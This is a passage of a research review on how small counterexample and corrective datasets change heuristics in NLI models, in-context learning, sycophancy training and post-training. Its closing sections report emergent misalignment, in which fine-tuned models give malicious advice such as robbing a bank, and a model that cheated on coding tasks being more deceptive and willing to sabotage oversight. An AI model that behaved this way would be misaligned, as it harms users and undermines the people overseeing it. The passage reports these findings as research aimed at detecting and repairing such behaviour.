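| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 73.7 |

Six models scored above 95% on validity and five below 70%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B did far better than a model more than three times as large.

### How a counterexample can work without training

In-context learning means putting solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the question. The demonstrations don't change the model's weights, but they do change the probability of each label, because the model predicts its next word from the text before it.

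One theory is that the model treats demonstrations as evidence about which familiar task it is supposed to do. Suppose it starts by assigning "say whether the words overlap" four times the probability of "say whether the second sentence follows". Demonstrations that fit both tasks equally well leave these odds unchanged, however many the prompt contains. A counterexample fits only the second task. If its label has a probability of 0.9 under that task and 0.1 under the other, the odds shift by a factor of nine, from 4 to 1 against the second task to 9 to 4 in its favour. Two or three counterexamples would then be almost conclusive.

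In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 demonstrations labelled 0 or 1, in which an intended feature and a shortcut feature predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. The test examples separated the two features, as a positive restaurant review does, so each answer showed which feature the model had followed. They tested the base model and a version with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow written instructions.

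The base and instruction-tuned models both usually followed sentiment in reviews. On MNLI, when entailment competed with word overlap, the base model followed overlap in 69.5% of cases and the instruction-tuned model in 39.2%. The base model followed genre even more often, in almost 90% of cases, but it followed entailment more often than negation words. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, which would have trained the model on the intended reading.

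They then tried to steer both models towards the intended feature. The table shows how often each model followed it, in percent, averaged over inference, toxicity and question answering.

| Prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ambiguous demonstrations | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Label words that name the intended feature | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| An instruction to use the intended feature | 41.1 | 71.3 |
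| An explanation after each demonstration | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Counterexamples in place of half the demonstrations | 52.4 | 68.5 |

Eight counterexamples among 16 demonstrations make the shortcut useless for predicting the labels. By the simple odds calculation, they should have been enough to rule it out, but the instruction-tuned model still followed it in nearly a third of cases. The base model's 52.4% is about what it would get by ignoring the shortcut and guessing, so the counterexamples may have weakened the heuristic without making the model use the intended feature.

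An instruction worked slightly better than the counterexamples for the instruction-tuned model but did almost nothing for the base model. Strong preferences for the intended feature were also hard to reverse. Si and colleagues used instructions and demonstrations to try to make the instruction-tuned model classify reviews by punctuation, but it kept classifying them by sentiment.

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023 and used at most 16 demonstrations because the models could only take short prompts. Newer models can take far more, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how those models perform. The comparison between kinds of prompt is more useful because it shows that a model can fail to use evidence in its prompt.

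### Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *DECODINGTRUST*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put revised examples and HANS pairs into prompts for the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first experiment, they used a minimally edited version of the test question with a different correct label as the demonstration, to see whether the model would copy that label.

The table gives percent accuracy on one of Kaushik and colleagues' NLI sets and on two grammar tasks from Warstadt and colleagues' MSGS. The second grammar task is to recognize "control" sentences, such as "Valerie hopes to disgust Jacqueline", and reject sentences like "Valerie proved to disgust Jacqueline".

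| Task | Model | No examples | Revised example only | 16 random examples | 16 random and the revised one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLI, revised premise | GPT-3.5 | 74 | 90 | 83 | 85 |
| NLI, revised premise | GPT-4 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| Main verb in "-ing" form | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 57 | 51 | 61 |
| Main verb in "-ing" form | GPT-4 | 62 | 84 | 76 | 86 |
| Control sentence | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 84 |
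| Control sentence | GPT-4 | 53 | 91 | 54 | 87 |

On control sentences, 16 random examples barely helped GPT-4, while a single revised version of the test question raised its accuracy by 38 points. This is only limited support for minimal pairs, because the grammar tasks have only two labels and the revised example always has the opposite one from the test question. A model could score 100% without knowing any grammar by choosing the opposite of the label on any near-copy in the prompt. The method is also impractical outside a test, since someone would have to write a correctly labelled variant of each question before asking it.

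In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues used the prompt to introduce heuristics. For each of six HANS constructions, they combined eight non-entailed pairs of that construction with eight ordinary entailed pairs from SNLI to create a misleading correlation between the construction and non-entailment. But the eight HANS pairs are also shortcut-only counterexamples, so the experiment shows what a small one-sided counterexample set does in a prompt. They tested each construction on 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for four of the constructions, with the gap between the two labels in brackets.

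| Construction | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, with the set | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, with the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 100 (1) | 95 (8) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Relative clause, subsequence pairs | 91 (10) | 90 (6) | 95 (9) | 100 (0) |
| Prepositional phrase | 89 (16) | 85 (22) | 96 (8) | 100 (0) |
| Clause after a verb | 59 (81) | 78 (30) | 58 (84) | 51 (98) |

Even without examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no trouble with passives, on which BERT had failed completely. The counterexamples removed GPT-4's few remaining errors on relative clauses and prepositional phrases but helped GPT-3.5 little with these structures.

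The last row is unusual because the same counterexamples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 19 points and lowered GPT-4's to chance. It covers pairs such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", which doesn't entail that the tourists shouted, and "The professors knew that the students ran", which does entail that they ran. The reported gaps don't show which way each model erred at first, but a matching set of eight entailed pairs had the reverse effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy to 56% and raising GPT-4's to 67%. This suggests that GPT-3.5 initially accepted too many of these clauses as entailed, as the heuristic predicts, while GPT-4 rejected too many. Counterexamples to a heuristic that a model doesn't use can make its existing errors worse.

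### What a high average can hide

GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy averaged 89% over the six HANS constructions, but it was much less accurate on one of them. It scored between 85% and 100% on five constructions and 58% on the sixth, clauses after a verb. On that construction, its accuracy was about 100% for one label and 16% for the other. GPT-4 could therefore be right about both "believed that" and "knew that" for the same clause at most 16% of the time.

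A model can fail on some variants of a question without following a heuristic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Errors from a heuristic would cluster on one kind of variant and recur whenever the question is repeated. Scoring related HANS pairs as a group, which counts as correct only if every answer is right, would reveal a heuristic that an average over 30,000 pairs hides.

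### Heuristics that appear during fine-tuning

If a model avoids a heuristic before fine-tuning and follows it afterwards, the fine-tuning data caused the change, as Utama and colleagues argued for RoBERTa-large. A counterexample set is then easier to design, because it only has to preserve the model's existing behavior. But there are also more alternatives to using one, such as writing a better prompt for the original model, fine-tuning on fewer examples, or limiting how far the weights move. A model fine-tuned with the counterexamples would have to score higher than the original model, since only repairing damage from fine-tuning is not an overall improvement.

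*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compares two commercial models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. For the "before" scores, the models were given prompts with a few examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini before | After | Gemini 2.0 Flash before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
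| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| Six harder inference sets | 64.8 | 59.6 | 76.9 | 65.9 |
| Five easier inference sets | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.4 |

After fine-tuning, both models did better on SNLI and worse on the harder sets, but they still did much better on the harder sets than DeBERTa-large, which averaged 48.4% after training on all of SNLI. The tests didn't include HANS, so the losses can't be traced to overlap or any other particular heuristic.

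Stacey and colleagues tried to reduce the loss on the harder sets by replacing up to 15% of the 10,000 pairs with more difficult ones. Using pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong didn't help, even though these should include counterexamples to its heuristics, probably because 54% of those inspected had wrong labels, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. Pairs on which GPT-4o-mini was uncertain had fewer wrong labels (24%), and using them recovered 1.5 of the 5.1 points lost on the harder sets. For Gemini, using long and complex machine-written pairs recovered 2.8 of the 11 points lost.

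The HANS scores for fine-tuned Llama and Qwen come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both models labeled nearly every entailed pair as entailment, but also more than half of the non-entailed pairs. This is the pattern of the overlap heuristic, though milder than in BERT. Gao and colleagues didn't report HANS scores from before fine-tuning, so the models may already have had this tendency. The small training set may also have contributed, since counterexamples to the heuristic are rare in MNLI and a small part of it contains very few.

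Another of their experiments shows that counterexamples in the training data don't always prevent a heuristic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose patients from written case descriptions, some of which included an early suggestion of what the illness might be. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that included one, and the other 30% were counterexamples to following it. That share of counterexamples is far larger than in any of the inversion sets, but following the suggestion was still right more often than not. After training, the model scored only 37.0% when the suggestion was misleading, against 65.8% on the same cases without a suggestion.

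Gao and colleagues propose describing the heuristic in words instead of adding examples. They compute the training loss three times for each example: once as usual (L₀), once with a sentence stating the right principle in front of it (L₊), and once with a sentence stating the misleading rule (L₋). The model then minimizes

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign penalizes the model for reaching the right answer when the text in front of it recommends the wrong rule. At test time, neither sentence is present.

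This worked very well on a toy task in which two rules both fit all 200 training examples. In f(15, 19) = 17, for example, the answer is both the first number plus two and the second minus two. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama followed the first rule on 65% of test items where the two rules gave different answers. With the added terms, it followed whichever rule the sentences favoured at least 96% of the time. The gains on HANS were much smaller. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about a point or less. Min and colleagues' 405 inverted pairs had raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs by 43 points, though BERT started lower and lost much more accuracy on the entailed ones.

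## What small corrective sets do in language-model post-training

Most of the experiments described so far taught models to choose a label. Chatbot developers fine-tune their models mainly to improve written answers. This stage, called post-training, follows pretraining and commonly takes three forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, often from a reward model that learns from people's choices between answers.

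All three can teach heuristics. If raters tend to prefer long answers, a reward model may learn to score answers by length. A counterexample is a pair in which the shorter answer is better, and the edited answer pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* work similarly. Most of the research on corrective sets deals with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The shortcut feature is whether the user supports a claim, and the intended feature is whether the claim is true, which gives the same four groups as in classification.

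| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user agrees with it | both features: agree | shortcut only: disagree |
| The user disagrees with it | intended only: agree | neither feature: disagree |

A model that contradicts every claim gets the shortcut-only cases right, just as a model that always answers "non-entailment" does on half of HANS.

### Extractable features under reinforcement learning

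Lovering and colleagues found that supervised models need fewer counterexamples when the intended feature is easy to extract relative to the shortcut. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether this also holds under RL. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The reward was high for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and for negative text if it didn't. They varied the share of shortcut-only prompts among the 24,576 training prompts. The table shows the share at which the model did well on shortcut-only test prompts.

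| Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Relative extractability | Shortcut-only prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| an even number of spaces | a dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% (about 12,300) |
| a high rating, such as 8/10 | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% (about 1,230) |
| "film" instead of "movie" | the word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% (about 250) |
| a dash at the start | an even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

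Lovering and colleagues' results predict this order. The thresholds probably look better than they should, because Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature.

Performance on intended-only prompts was less encouraging. It improved in the rating task as the share of shortcut-only prompts rose, but in most of the harder tasks the model never learned to handle intended-only prompts. In the space-counting task, a large share of shortcut-only prompts also ruined performance on prompts with both features, apparently because the model had learned to write negative text every time. Lovering and colleagues had seen a much smaller version of this problem in supervised training.

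RL may be more prone to this partly because a model has to produce the right answer before it can be rewarded for it. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, worth 1 and 0, and the model gives the right one with probability p. Supervised training raises the log-odds of the right answer with a gradient of 1 − p. In basic RL, the expected reward is p, so the average gradient is p(1 − p). The supervised gradient is twice as large at p = 0.5 and a hundred times as large at p = 0.01 (0.99 against 0.0099). A counterexample that the model almost always gets wrong therefore has very little influence in basic RL.

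Some RL methods narrow this gap by sampling several answers to each prompt and rescaling the rewards within the group. But if each answer has a probability p = 0.01 of being right, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong 92% of the time, which leaves no right answer to reinforce.

### Training with 10% or 90% spurious data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a preference method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models, first for the 10% data and then for the 90% data.

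| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| contain a common word, such as "the" | 55 → 57 | 78 → 78 | 80 → 81 |
| are always between 1 and 5 | 54 → 64 | 79 → 78 | 80 → 75 |
| **Questions about a document** | | | |
| contain a particular word | 47 → 47 | 31 → 31 | 31 → 31 |
| contain a date | 40 → 42 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 32 |
| come from the last part of the document | 44 → 32 | 31 → 30 | 30 → 29 |
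| say that there is no answer | 47 → 11 | 31 → 28 | 31 → 20 |
| **Following instructions** | | | |
| use a vocabulary of three words | 39 → 33 | 40 → 37 | 38 → 40 |
| obey a word limit and end sentences with a set word | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| avoid one word and end sentences with another | 0 → 0 | 12 → 13 | 0 → 1 |

Irrelevant words and dates did almost no harm, even at 90%. The large losses came from patterns that changed what the model was learning to do. For example, if nine in ten of the good answers say that there is no answer, a model that learns to give that response has learned the task in its training data.

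Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in mathematics and SFT is better for questions about documents. But the comparison is unfair, because SFT ran for three passes through the data and the other methods for one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high. DPO scored between 28% and 31% on document questions whatever the pattern, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. The paper doesn't give scores from before training, which would show whether it had.

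The experiment also provides little evidence about how many counterexamples a model needs. An example without the misleading pattern is usually neutral. To contradict the pattern, an example would need a bad answer that contains the date, either alone or paired with a good answer that lacks it.

### Synthetic data against sycophancy

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a set that does contain counterexamples. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" has positive sentiment. They then put each claim into a template in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with it and asks for the model's opinion. The data contain all four groups from the table at the start of this section, so a model can't do well by always agreeing or always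 disagreeing.

They drew 100,000 of these prompts and removed those whose claims the model misjudged when the prompt gave no user opinion. They mixed the rest with ordinary instruction data in a five-to-one ratio and fine-tuned four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM for 1,000 steps. The training run was short, but the set was far larger than Min and colleagues' 1,215 inversions.

The effects spread beyond the training data, which had no mathematics or opinion questions. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Before training, the three larger models tended to agree with clearly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user did. After training, they rejected nearly all of them, but the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead agreed with every one. Without the filtering step, a 62-billion-parameter model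 also behaved erratically.

Every sum in this test was false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues tried adding correct sums but gave up because the models couldn't reliably recognize them as correct, even with no user opinion in the prompt.

Later work suggests that training of this kind can make models too stubborn. Beigi, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on similar data in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). When a user's question contained a mistake, accuracy rose from 7–12% to 20–24%, still less than half the models' accuracy without the mistake. The improvement didn't carry over to cases where users challenged an answer the model had already given. In those cases, the Llama 2 model's score fell from 12.4% before training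 to 8.2% after.

Beigi and colleagues also collected 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly, then had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The fine-tuned models accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. The same models accepted 61% to 75% when they were prompted to think step by step and given no extra training. There is no figure for the models with neither the prompt nor the training.

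The stubbornness follows from the design of the data. In Wei and colleagues' set, the user's opinion carries no information about the truth, so the best policy is to ignore it. Outside the set, users are often right. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time. If the model initially considers its own answer and the user's equally likely, the opinion should shift the odds to 4 to 1 for the user's answer. If the model is initially 99% sure of its own answer, the odds should still be about 25 to 1 for that answer. The model is meant to weigh the opinion against what it knows, but the filtering step removes the claims it doesn't know, where an opinion would help most.

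### Correct hints lose their effect too

Consistency training, a newer approach, needs no correct labels. The model first answers a question without any hint, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt includes the user's opinion. The two prompts form a minimal pair, but unlike Kaushik and colleagues' revisions, the edit changes the shortcut feature and keeps the target answer the same. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on several Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The trained models followed wrong suggestions less often and did no worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training each model on answers it had just written almost always worked better than training it on older answers from GPT-3.5.

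That test used only wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct ones in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied four versions of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,213 questions with a suggested answer at the start of the prompt. They then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drops for correct and wrong suggestions never differed by more than seven points.

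The fix's effectiveness also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When the suggestion came first, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of its harmful influence on the test questions. When it came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%. Varying the position in training made the benefit more even across positions, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start of the prompt.

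In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own answers to prompts that contained no suggestions. On Gemma, this achieved two thirds of the reduction in suggestion-following that the corresponding consistency method achieved for the trained type of suggestion, so part of that method's success may not be specific to it. On Llama, the same control made the model follow suggestions more.

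If training a model to resist bad hints also makes it less responsive to good ones, the obvious remedy is to include examples of both. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this with DPO on four open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In their "pressure" examples, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, and the model should keep its correct answer. In their "evidence" examples, the model has made a mistake and should correct it after reading a relevant note. The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Less yielding to pressure and more updating on evidence are both improvements.

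| Dataset | Pressure examples only: yielding | Pressure examples only: updating | Both kinds: yielding | Both kinds: updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −27 | 0 | −21 | +12 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | −42 | +10 | −47 | +14 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −33 | −54 | −26 | +1 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −26 | −18 | +11 | +7 |

Training on pressure examples alone did more harm than good on EX-FEVER, but it improved both behaviours on PopQA, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Adding evidence examples removed the damage on EX-FEVER, but the combined training didn't work everywhere. On mathematics, the model yielded more often than before training, and Qwen3 8B, which seldom yielded to begin with, improved in both behaviours on only one of the four datasets.

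As with the sexism data, a corrective set needs examples on both sides of the distinction it is meant to teach. The measured size of the trade-off also depends on the test. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that it varies with how much a model is allowed to write before it answers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a narrow training set changing a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 coding examples, and also with bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly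 rob a bank.

They then continued training the insecure-code model on correct examples. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on good health advice, the share was 0.5%. The paper reports using 120 secure-code examples, but 35 steps of four examples make 140, and a summary table lists 200. By any of these counts, the corrective set was at most about a thirtieth the size of the set that caused the misalignment.

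The order of training seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in a single set of 6,000 examples. When 75% of the set was insecure, the model still became mildly misaligned, even though the set included 1,500 secure examples, ten times as many as the later repair used. Order may also partly explain why small numbers of examples had such large effects in Liu and colleagues' inoculation experiments.

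Wang and colleagues attribute the breadth of the misalignment to a feature the model already had. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that is most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A model can fit examples of insecure code by learning to write insecure code or by adopting the character of someone who would, and adopting the character affects its responses on every other subject too. As in the Missed Connection Hypothesis, a few examples have wide effects because they draw on something learned in pretraining.

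The two repairs also fit this account. Secure code contradicts both the malicious character and the habit of writing insecure code, but good health advice contradicts only the character. This would explain why the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues also tested a wider range of bad behaviours. All of them declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

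Small sets don't generally have broad effects, however. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written text produced broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned from the start. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

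RL can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned on other subjects, more so in a version without safety training. A score for each answer carries much less information than a full example answer, so they infer that the misaligned character must be easy for the model to find. The stronger effect without safety training also makes sense if RL mostly amplifies behavior that a model already produces occasionally.

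### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

A repair that takes 35 steps probably changes little in the model. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes in small models with known abilities. They pretrained a model to count letters in strings, with many examples for "a" and very few for "b", then fine-tuned it to count "b". In the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always or usually one more than the number of a's. The model could therefore use a heuristic based on an ability it already had, counting the a's and adding one.

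The models appear to have done that, since they counted b's well only when this relationship held. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, and a probe could still detect the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the part added by fine-tuning a wrapper. When pretraining had included more practice with "b", the model learned to count b's correctly as long as some of the fine-tuning examples broke the pattern. This agrees with the findings of Lovering and colleagues and Warstadt and colleagues on extractability and pretraining.

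Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the ability to write plot twists from models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between a model whose twists had become rare and a control model that had never been trained on any, since both started retraining with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories with the higher of two learning rates and 44% with the lower, compared with 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps, all three were at 75% or more. The ability had survived fine-tuning, but it gave the model only a modest head start.

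A toy calculation shows how a small change inside a model can cause a large change in its behaviour. Suppose a user's suggestion adds 3 points to the score of the suggested answer, and the model's own knowledge adds 2 points to the correct one. The model follows the user. If training lowers the suggestion's contribution from 3 points to 1, the model gives the correct answer, but the parts that detect the suggestion and pass it on are still there. Later training that adds back slightly more than 1 point would restore the old behaviour.

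Gupta and colleagues found something similar in language models. Consistency training reduced the influence of a few attention heads already known to carry a suggestion to the answer, but the models still used them. After training, resetting those heads to their values without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, whereas resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

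A thin change can still survive further training, though. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected models on harmless instruction data for 125 steps, the models followed suggestions more often, but so did the original model after the same training. Once they subtracted that general effect, none of the Gemma models had clearly relapsed. Nobody has tested whether it takes fewer insecure examples to make the repaired GPT-4o misaligned again than to misalign an ordinary GPT-4o.

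### Contested labels and unknown heuristics

A counterexample needs a correct label, which may not exist in post-training. Wei and colleagues could build counterexamples because they took labeled claims from classification datasets. Their questions about politics have no right answer, so for those they could only measure how often a model matched the user. A lower rate isn't always better, because a model that agrees with a user about a contested question may be flattering the user or may have reached the same view independently.

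Consistency training needs no labels because it uses the model's own answer as the target, but that answer can be wrong. The user's suggested answer was correct in 239 of Gupta and colleagues' training questions. Gemma's own answer disagreed with the suggestion in 144 of these and Llama's in 114, so in about half the cases where the user was right, the training taught the model to stick to a mistake. Using the correct labels to fix or discard such targets didn't make the models more selective and mostly weakened the whole effect.

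For emergent misalignment, another language model labels responses using a written definition. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition than Betley and colleagues, counting a wish for more power as misaligned only if it was malicious. They used this definition to measure the 0.1% and 0.5% misalignment that remained after the repair.

Writing counterexamples also requires knowing what the heuristic is. That was feasible for NLI, where the task is narrow and the sentences are short. A chatbot's answers can vary in many more ways, and naming a heuristic doesn't settle details such as where in the prompt the user's opinion appears.

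Looking inside a model may reveal problems that no test has covered. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though 0% of the model's answers were misaligned. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for when they picked this feature, and they leave open whether the method would find a kind nobody had thought of.
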